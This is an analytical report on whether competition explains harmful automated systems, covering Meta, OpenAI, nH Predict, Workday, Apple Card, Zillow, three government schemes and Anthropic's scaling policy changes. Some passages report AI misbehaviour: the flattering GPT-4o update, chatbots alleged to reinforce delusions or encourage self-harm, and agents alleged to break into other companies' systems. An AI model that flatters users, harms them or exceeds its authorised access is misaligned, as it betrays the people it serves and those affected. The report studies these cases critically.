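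Facebook publicly justified the 2018 change as good for users' well-being and expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. The internal documents also show a commercial reason. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. This fear is not evidence that a particular competitor was taking users.

TikTok cannot have been the reason, because it became available in the United States under that name only in August 2018. Facebook still had other rivals, including YouTube and Snapchat, so it was not strictly a monopoly. But it had already chosen a harmful proxy, and was reluctant to abandon it, when it faced less competition for attention than it would a few years later.

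### Competition with TikTok

The later records refer to TikTok explicitly. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal's *Instagram Stumbles in Push to Mimic TikTok* reported on an internal Meta document about Reels, the short videos Instagram introduced in 2020. According to the document, Instagram users were spending 17.6 million hours a day watching Reels, less than a tenth of the 197.8 million hours spent on TikTok. Meta objected that the figures were out of date. The same year, the Verge published a memo in which Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, told staff to make the feed recommend more posts from strangers, much as TikTok does.

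Meta argued in court that this competition is intense, after the US Federal Trade Commission sued to break it up as a monopolist. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the agency had not proved its case, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete for the same users. By then Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Meta had an interest in emphasising its rivals, but the judge relied on data about what users did as well as on the company's statements.

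These records link a product change to a named competitor. They don't show that the new feeds were worse for users, or that Meta skipped a test to build them faster. Many people evidently like recommended videos. Likewise, in the model of competition for attention, a second platform can leave users better or worse off.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025, the Reuters article *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Horwitz, 2025) reported that more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. The rules also allowed chatbots to produce false information as long as they labelled it as untrue. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages about children mistaken,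 and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

The company had written these rules down and several departments had approved them, so the failure cannot be attributed solely to unforeseen model behavior. The rules do not include Meta's reasons for choosing them, but employees told Reuters that they reflected a wish to increase engagement, and that Zuckerberg had complained in meetings that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

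In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing employees familiar with the remarks, that Zuckerberg had pushed for looser limits on Meta's chatbots and said, "I missed out on Snapchat and TikTok, I won't miss on this". Meta denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. If the employees remembered correctly, the fear of missing the next popular product affected how Meta built its chatbots. But their account is a recollection, not a document, and it does not connect the remark to the specific rules about children. The written evidence does not connect the chatbot rules to a rival or to growth.

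### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' main case against Meta was about Facebook and Instagram, not chatbots. In a 2023 lawsuit, they alleged that Meta had designed features that drove children and teenagers to use the apps compulsively, misled the public about the risks, and illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and the two sides settled eight days later. A federal judge approved the deal with 29 of the states the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing.

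Reports of the settlement amount vary. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) reports up to $17 billion over ten years in a settlement with 51 attorneys general. Meta (2026) announced about $18 billion and 52 attorneys general. The difference appears to be Texas, which made a separate agreement. AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) gives a combined total of about $18 billion for the two agreements.

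About 30% of the money and some of the limits on teenagers' use depend on what Meta's competitors do. The table uses Meta's figures.

| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for under-18s | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app |
| Block at night | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| How long these two limits last | Five years | Ten years |
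| Total payment | About $12.7 billion | About $18 billion |

Parents can lift the daily limit. Meta's wording implies that even under the stricter version, a teenager who uses both apps could spend two hours a day on them. Other terms apply whatever the rivals do. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default, let them choose a feed without personalised recommendations, mute most notifications during school hours, and give an independent auditor access to its systems and internal documents.

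In its announcement, Meta named YouTube and TikTok as the rivals that must act, while Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap. The rivals can meet the condition by settling, by complying voluntarily under outside verification, or by becoming subject to a law with equivalent rules. A similar app from a company that does not yet compete with Meta could also undo the condition if it attracted at least five million teenagers and held them for at least 30 minutes a day for four months in a row. If another platform settles comparable claims with a state on better terms, that state must offer Meta the same treatment.

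Meta explained the arrangement by arguing that when teenagers are restricted on one app, "they simply move to another". Platformer, a technology newsletter, called this a "game of prisoner's dilemma" with YouTube and TikTok. The terms are a rare case of a company stating in a binding agreement how much further it would go if its rivals did the same. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, partly agreed, calling the harm "an industry-wide problem" in OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

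Meta's explanation calls for caution because the company had just left a trial and would gain from having its competitors restricted. Meta also accepted a two-hour limit and a nighttime block without waiting for anyone else, so competition had not made such limits impossible. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had always had the resources to protect children better. The new factor in August 2026 was the threat of a verdict, which works like the liability in the two-firm game.

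Competition also does not easily explain why the settlement left some features alone. The agreement does not address infinite scroll, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* objects that important engagement-maximising features stay on by default. If competition were the only obstacle, Meta could have offered to remove these features too once its rivals did the same. Perhaps it made no such offer because the features make money with or without competition, or because the states did not insist.

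Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, describes Meta's conditional extra payment of $5 billion to the states as a bounty for imposing rules on its competitors, and reports finding no precedent for it. A month after Meta's deal, TikTok settled with Alabama on similar-looking terms, agreeing to pay $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with it. Such conditional payments might lead to common limits, so that no platform has to fear losing teenagers to the others. But they also give public officials a financial reason to prefer the rules one company negotiated, even if other rules would be better for teenagers.

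### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company told the public ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions, and encouraged or helped people to harm themselves or others. The suits also cover AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. California sued OpenAI separately over the break-ins in November. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026), the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

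Bernard and Hendrix point out that the states behind the eight complaints share the same lawyers and that long passages are identical. The complaints are therefore not independent investigations, and agreement between them adds little to their credibility.

The states argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to manipulate users, hold their attention and make them dependent. The GPT-4o update supports part of this, because OpenAI has acknowledged that user feedback probably made the model more flattering. It does not support the claim that OpenAI did this deliberately. OpenAI said the flattery was unintended and withdrew the update within days, although employees' accounts in the New York Times suggest that the company knew the version it chose brought people back more often.

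The states allege that OpenAI moved from one release to the next without enough safety testing and ignored warnings from whistleblowers. They also say it did not fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that prosecutors attribute the alleged conduct to a reckless pursuit of profit, which is a broader motive than rivalry.

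The states add that ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market. That share could be evidence for or against competitive pressure as the cause, because a company with so many users has a lot to lose if it falls behind but can also withstand a delay better than a small competitor can. The published accounts of the suits link OpenAI's conduct to profit and engagement but do not identify a decision it made because of a particular rival. The Raines' allegation about Google's launch is more specific, and so easier to prove or refute.

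OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading" protections for young people that many other AI products lack, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August 2026, it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards and parental controls. All the harms alleged in the complaints may date from before then, according to Fortune, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews products for children, reported in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one.

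OpenAI also called for rules that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta had made a similar appeal in August. Common rules would remove the disadvantage a company faces when it takes precautions that its rivals don't. But the appeal is not evidence that competition caused the earlier failures, and OpenAI's claim to have protections its rivals lack suggests that a company can add some protections without waiting for its rivals.

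## Court and company records on automated decisions about people

Insurers, employers, banks and governments use software to make decisions about people. Governments have no competitors, so their failures help test whether competitive pressure explains the commercial ones.

### Rehabilitation care and nH Predict

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, covers stays in a nursing facility for patients who still need skilled care when they leave hospital. Just over half of the people eligible for Medicare belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when care costs less. Under traditional Medicare in 2022, a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost $14,650 on average and 30 days of care at home cost $1,907, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority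 staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need to stay. Its owner, naviHealth, manages care after hospital for several insurers. UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in 2020. The software compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million earlier patients and predicts a discharge date. In 2019 it predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days. Her insurer, a naviHealth customer, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself. A judge later called that decision "at best, speculative". The health news site STAT told her story in a 2023 series, which appears on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

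In 2022, naviHealth expected its case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the days the software had projected, according to internal documents that STAT obtained. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to a manager's patients as a group, so ten patients with 100 predicted days between them could stay 101 days in total.

The target applied to a manager's patients as a group rather than to each patient, but it still left little room for chance. Suppose a manager has 27 patients, the software correctly predicts an average stay of 16 days, and patients' actual needs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 8 days. The expected total is 432 days, and the target allows about four more, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 42 days in either direction. A manager who gave every patient exactly the care they needed would therefore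 miss the target nearly half the time.

Several former employees told STAT that the predictions were useful and that the problem was how managers applied them. Managers had turned a forecast for the average patient into a poorly specified target for staff. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance targets, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth replied that doctors made every denial using Medicare's criteria, and naviHealth said the target was only one of several measures of performance.

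Patients and their doctors had little chance to dispute a prediction. Insurers told one hospital employee who asked for explanations that the information was proprietary, and naviHealth had published no study of the software's accuracy. Ziad Obermeyer, whose audit had exposed bias in a cost-based health score, told STAT that the length of past stays also depends on family support and money. Software trained on data about those stays can learn these inequalities.

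According to the Senate report, UnitedHealth's insurance business, UnitedHealthcare, denied 8.7% of requests for post-hospital care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care barely changed. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the insurer.

These figures are weaker evidence against nH Predict than they seem, because they cover requests for admission, while the software mainly predicts how long admitted patients will stay. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not decide admissions, but one current and one former employee told STAT that naviHealth had used it to screen requests until the summer of 2023. Other software may also have affected the figures. In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee learned that a different automated tool had shortened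 reviews and increased denials in tests. According to the minutes, denials increased because of evidence that the original reviews had missed. The committee tentatively approved the tool a month later.

The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from an allegation in a 2023 lawsuit about how many denials are reversed on appeal. It is misleading as an error rate for all denials because the same complaint alleges that just 0.2% of policyholders appeal, as The Hospitalist reports. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials and won 18, their success rate would be 90%, but nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) traces the claim's latest revival to social media posts about the lawsuit. Federal inspectors provided a better estimate for the industry when they reviewed a sample of denied requests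 from 2019 and concluded that insurers should have approved 13% of them.

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, now depends on what the company promised its members. Plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would decide claims, but the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict software instead. A judge dismissed several other claims because federal law overrides them. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the software's goals, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, the performance reviews of the staff who recommended care, and the work of its internal AI Review Board (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code or the data.

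The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they did not know about the nH Predict software. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to add the defence that courts cannot reopen prices filed with a regulator. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed three days later, denies any liability. At that point the plaintiffs had not yet asked the court to let them represent all affected members, and no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced doctors' judgement.

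If the plaintiffs are right about the overpayment, buyers could not see an important part of the plan's quality. People usually join a plan before they need rehabilitation and learn only afterwards how it handles serious illness. Competition for members then gives an insurer more reason to offer low premiums or dental care than generous coverage of nursing home stays.

The clearest sign of such competition in the Senate report involves another insurer, CVS, and a different AI tool. In April 2021 a CVS vice president asked colleagues to find $19.5 million in savings for the company's 2022 Medicare business. One proposal was to introduce Post-Acute Analytics, which used AI to reduce spending on nursing facilities. A colleague wrote, "They need the moves fast for their bid." The subcommittee's staff believe that "bid" meant the annual offer each insurer submits to Medicare. A lower bid can pay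 for extra benefits that attract members, so the email links the AI tool to competition between insurers. CVS later projected savings of $77.3 million over three years, but ended the programme in 2023.

No comparable document about nH Predict has become public. Former employees attributed the stricter use of its predictions to the change of owner in 2020, not to a new competitor. naviHealth also served Humana, one of UnitedHealthcare's main rivals, so the software did not give UnitedHealthcare an exclusive advantage. An insurer that received a fixed payment per member would profit from shorter stays even without competitors.

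UnitedHealthcare's denials rose while the Medicare Advantage market was becoming more concentrated. The three largest insurers' share of members grew from 32% in 2008 to 58% in 2023, although national shares are a poor guide to the choice of plans in a particular county. The large insurers also differed. CVS kept its denial rate for care after a hospital stay roughly stable between 2019 and 2022, but it required advance approval for 57.5% more requests, while its membership grew by about 40%.

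### Job applications and Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect, score and sort job applications. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 and says its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). Mobley and four other plaintiffs allege discrimination by race, age and disability. They argue that the software learned from biased data or copied employers' past discrimination, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but they have not yet had to prove this.

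American employment discrimination law is mainly about employers, so the plaintiffs had to explain why it also covers Workday, a software supplier. The court rejected their argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could have acted as the employers' agent, because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

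An employer usually cannot inspect or repair the model it rents. If only employers were liable, bias would hurt the supplier only when customers complained or left. Holding the supplier directly liable works like the expected damages in the two-firm game and makes testing worthwhile for the supplier even if no customer asks for it.

In May 2025 the court allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue their age claims together. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the bar for this step as low. Workday had objected that its tools' effects on applicants vary between employers, partly because a tool may learn from each employer's own workforce. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), the court still found that the applicants shared one alleged injury, the loss of a chance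 to compete on equal terms.

The group could be enormous. Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025) reports that Workday told the court its system had handled about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the relevant period. But the figure is a count of applications rather than people, and it doesn't show how many rejections the AI tools influenced.

The discrimination case against Workday was still at an early stage in 2026. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026) describes it as a test of how far older discrimination laws apply to automated hiring. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, a position the judge called "odd" for a Californian company, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June the court refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias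 case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026). The law firm Duane Morris stresses that this was not a final ruling on the merits.

The published accounts of the case contain no allegation that a rival supplier influenced Workday's design. If anything, the scale of Workday's business raises the opposite concern, that employers rely on too few suppliers. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 20% of the time. If their systems make unrelated errors, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five use one system with the same settings, the chance is 1 in 5.

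More suppliers with different models would then protect applicants, even though applicants cannot choose the supplier. The benefit would be smaller if Workday's tools adapt to each employer, as the company argued, or if competing suppliers trained their models on similar records of past hiring.

### Credit limits and the Apple Card

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card credit card in the United States in August 2019. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. He said customer service staff blamed the algorithm and could not explain the difference. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's.

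New York's Department of Financial Services analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (March 2021) and found no unlawful discrimination against women. Men and women with similar credit records had generally received similar terms. Spouses who share their money can still have different credit records, for instance if one has only used cards on the other's account, and a lender may lawfully consider this difference. The department did criticise the bank's customer service and its poor explanations of its decisions.

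A complaint about a biased model had thus revealed that the decision system was opaque. Better explanations might have settled the matter in 2019, because applicants told that a short credit history had lowered their limit could have checked the record and corrected any mistakes. The finding does not establish that credit records are fair in a wider sense, since a lender that treats equal records equally may still give a low limit to a woman who has had fewer chances to build a credit history.

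In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that Apple had failed to pass on tens of thousands of customers' disputes about charges to Goldman, and that Goldman had mishandled many of those it did receive. These failures did not involve the credit algorithm. The companies had launched the card even though third parties had warned Goldman that the dispute system was not ready. The bureau ordered Goldman to pay a $45 million penalty and at least $19.8 million to customers, and Apple to pay a $25 million penalty.

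The companies' contract entitled Apple to claim $25 million for every 90 days by which Goldman delayed the launch. One such delay would have cost less than half of the $64.8 million Goldman eventually had to pay. If the bank had foreseen both sums and considered nothing else, it should have waited 90 days if doing so had at least a 39% chance of preventing the failures. But while the contract stated exactly how much a delay could cost, nobody at Goldman could have known the size of a penalty five years in advance.

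The pressure to launch on time therefore came from a business partner. Rivalry may have mattered earlier, when banks were seeking the contract. CNBC reported in 2019 that Citigroup had been in advanced talks with Apple but withdrew over doubts that the card would be profitable enough. A bank competing for a famous partner may accept harsher terms than one with no rivals. The bureau did not investigate whether competition explains the penalty for delay, and Apple might have demanded one from a bank without competitors too.

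### House prices and Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018. Its service, Zillow Offers, used software to forecast what a home would resell for a few months later. Zillow offered the owner cash, made light repairs and put the home back on the market. By early 2021 it was buying far fewer homes than its rival Opendoor.

According to the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (2021), Zillow's managers started a programme called Project Ketchup, a pun on "catch up", and raised offers above the pricing software's figures so that more homeowners would accept. Shareholders gave a similar account in a lawsuit.

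A company that competes for homes can easily pay too much, even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose a home will resell for $300,000, and each buyer's forecast is equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. If a single buyer offers its forecast price and the owner will take any offer, the buyer pays $300,000 on average. If two buyers make independent forecasts, the owner takes the higher offer, which is $320,000 three times out of four, and the average price rises to $310,000. With three buyers, it rises to $315,000. Economists call this the winner's curse. A careful buyer lowers its offers to allow for it, but Zillow raised its offers.

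In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. It expected to sell many of its homes for less than it had paid, so it reduced their recorded value by $304 million. On 2 November it announced that it would close its home-buying service and dismiss about a quarter of its staff. The division lost $881 million that year. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that home prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

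Of the four commercial cases, this one offers the most direct evidence of competitive pressure, because it involves a particular rival and a specific change to the system's output. If Zillow had been the only company making instant offers, it would have had no rival to catch up with and could have offered less. Rivalry was probably not the only cause, because Zillow also wanted to grow and the pandemic had made house prices unusually hard to predict. Competition also did not force every company to fail in the same way. Opendoor bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and stayed in business, although it lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 when the market weakened.

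Zillow's shareholders and the employees who lost their jobs bore most of the losses, while homeowners who had accepted its inflated offers gained. The mistakes appeared in the company's accounts within months, so its managers had the information and the motive to stop. By contrast, when an insurer cuts off nursing care too early, its accounts show lower costs and the patient bears the harm.

### Three governments without competitors

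Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then had no income and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The software would divide A$13,000 by 26 and record the student as having concealed A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The student then had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips several years old.

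The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme "crude and cruel". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that using averages in this way would require new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet promised large savings and stated that no new law was necessary. Tribunal members later rejected some debts based on averages, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department kept the scheme running without asking a higher court to decide whether the method was lawful.

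Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared benefit claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to people whose records did not match, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not answer within ten days, it could record the mismatch as fraud. The state then demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 became a debt of $5,000 before interest.

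The agency later reviewed 22,427 findings that the software had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. About 44% were wrong in cases where an employee had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but judging by the second figure, adding a person to the process seems to be a poor safeguard if that person tends to accept the software's findings. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had wrongly accused.

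The Dutch tax authority used a model to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and the officials who checked a claim did not learn why the model had selected it. Officials could demand a full year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay €200 of the childcare costs could owe €10,000.

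The highest administrative court upheld this strict interpretation of the law until 2019, so appeals seldom helped. The authority had also promised that its fraud checks would recover enough money to pay for themselves, which gave it a reason to find fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and the state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

| System | Financial aim | People affected | Known errors |
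|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Savings promised in the national budget | About 433,000 | Debts based only on averaged income had no legal basis |
| MiDAS | Lower staff costs and more money from fraud cases | About 40,000 accused | 93% of fully automated findings |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Fraud checks that paid for themselves | More than 40,000 parents | No overall rate |

None of these agencies could lose customers to a rival, yet they used misleading proxies, hid their reasons and let software overrule or replace human judgement. Each had a financial target, and the people it accused found it hard to appeal. Similarly, naviHealth's case managers had a numerical target, and few of the patients whose care they managed appealed. A harmful system at a company with competitors is therefore not, by itself, evidence that competition caused the harm. Showing that competition caused the harm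 from nH Predict, or from Workday if the plaintiffs prove bias, would require evidence like that about Zillow, where managers made a decision because of a rival.

The public cases only partly indicate how a company would behave with fewer competitors, because a benefits agency can compel people to pay, while a monopolist still has to persuade them to buy. Private companies that compete for government contracts also supplied much of MiDAS, although the state decided how to use the software and what penalties to impose. The three cases therefore show that such failures can occur without competition, but not how common they would be in a less competitive market.

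Their failures also lasted longer than that of Zillow Offers. Zillow closed its service within a year of when it began trying to catch up with Opendoor. The Australian government relied on averages alone until November 2019, about four years after the first trials. It stopped when it was about to lose a court case over one woman's debt.

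## Company records on safety testing at frontier AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both mention competitors, so they show how each company expects competition to affect its precautions. The companies date each version, so readers can see when a promise changed and what reason the company gave.

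### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted mainly of conditional promises. If a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards ready, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with the required safeguards (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). Scaling here means training more powerful models.

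The promise had an exception from the start. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, covered a much more ordinary situation, in which another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its model would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

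Anthropic introduced demanding safeguards under this policy. In May 2025 it activated ASL-3, which included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It adopted these filters even though it had strong competitors at the time. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal account, Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, says he believes Anthropic's models would be easier to trick into giving such help without something like the policy. Also in May 2025, however, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company said the threats in question did not call for this protection, and it did not mention competition.

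### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the promise to pause. In the introduction, the company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do.

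For some risks, Anthropic promises much less than it recommends for the industry. If a model could help experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation to the industry would probably require security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing the model, a level Anthropic no longer promises to reach alone.

The company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do, and no particular rival had forced the change. This is still competitive pressure, since firms in the race models also act on expectations, but outsiders cannot easily check what a company expected.

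Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too in its announcement of the new version. It said its danger thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet achieve the highest of its five levels of security for AI models. A monopolist would face the same technical problem but could wait for a solution.

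Karnofsky puts less weight on rivals than the official text does. In Karnofsky's account, the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, the worst of which was the promise's effect on Anthropic's own risk assessments. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. This evidence is valuable because it comes from an insider and embarrasses the company. It suggests that a strict promise can weaken oversight if keeping it would be very expensive, since employees then have a reason to interpret doubtful test results favourably. Rivals raise the expense, although a monopolist that stopped selling new models would lose money too.

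Anthropic called the problem one of collective action, in which everyone would be better off if all showed restraint. Karnofsky does not see the race as a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks some companies slightly behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. In the two-firm game, each firm earned 10 if both tested and 7 if both shipped early. A firm that instead expected to earn 12 from a race, because it thought it would win, would turn down a joint slowdown. If Karnofsky is right about these companies, only a law or an expected liability would restrain them, not a voluntary agreement.

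### Commitments that depend on rivals

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic set out what it would do in three competitive situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay a model if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor is close to one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
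| All competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall level of protection | Yes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic made no promise to delay in that case, where rivalry would put it under the most pressure. The first two commitments also apply only to models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of large, leading research teams, a threshold that Williams and Freund call very high. And Anthropic conceded that it would often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it was in.

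Under the third commitment, competition could help spread precautions. If another company develops a better filter and Anthropic can copy it cheaply, customers of both are safer. But a company might adopt such a low-cost safeguard even without the commitment.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April 2026, stated more clearly that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which Anthropic called a clarification, not a significant change. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The trust must also approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

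Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in July, reduced the policy's reach in two ways. Anthropic had promised to show its unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance. Under the new version, it has to show them to only 200 employees, and the others receive a lightly edited copy. The new version also specifies that AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the "highly capable" threshold if other factors keep the overall rate of progress constant. In that case, the commitments about leading and matching rivals would not yet apply. Anthropic justified the first change by the sensitivity of the information and the second by the difficulty of defining the threshold. Its policy page still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

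### A broken promise or an honest correction

Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. In their view, the company could keep its promise and fall behind, formally keep it but use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last option because using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk its own model added. They also welcome the new risk reports, which cover models the company uses only internally.

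Williams and Freund remain concerned that other companies might copy Anthropic's weaker safeguards without the added transparency. Eleven companies had adopted similar policies after Anthropic published the first one, which is some evidence that competitors copy each other's precautions. Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind.

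Mowshowitz is harsher and considers the third version a broken promise, because it allowed Anthropic to be the first to cross a threshold. The second version had allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer crossed first or was about to. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, as recalling more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. Such assurances helped the company by making people more willing to work for it or to tolerate its part in the race. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

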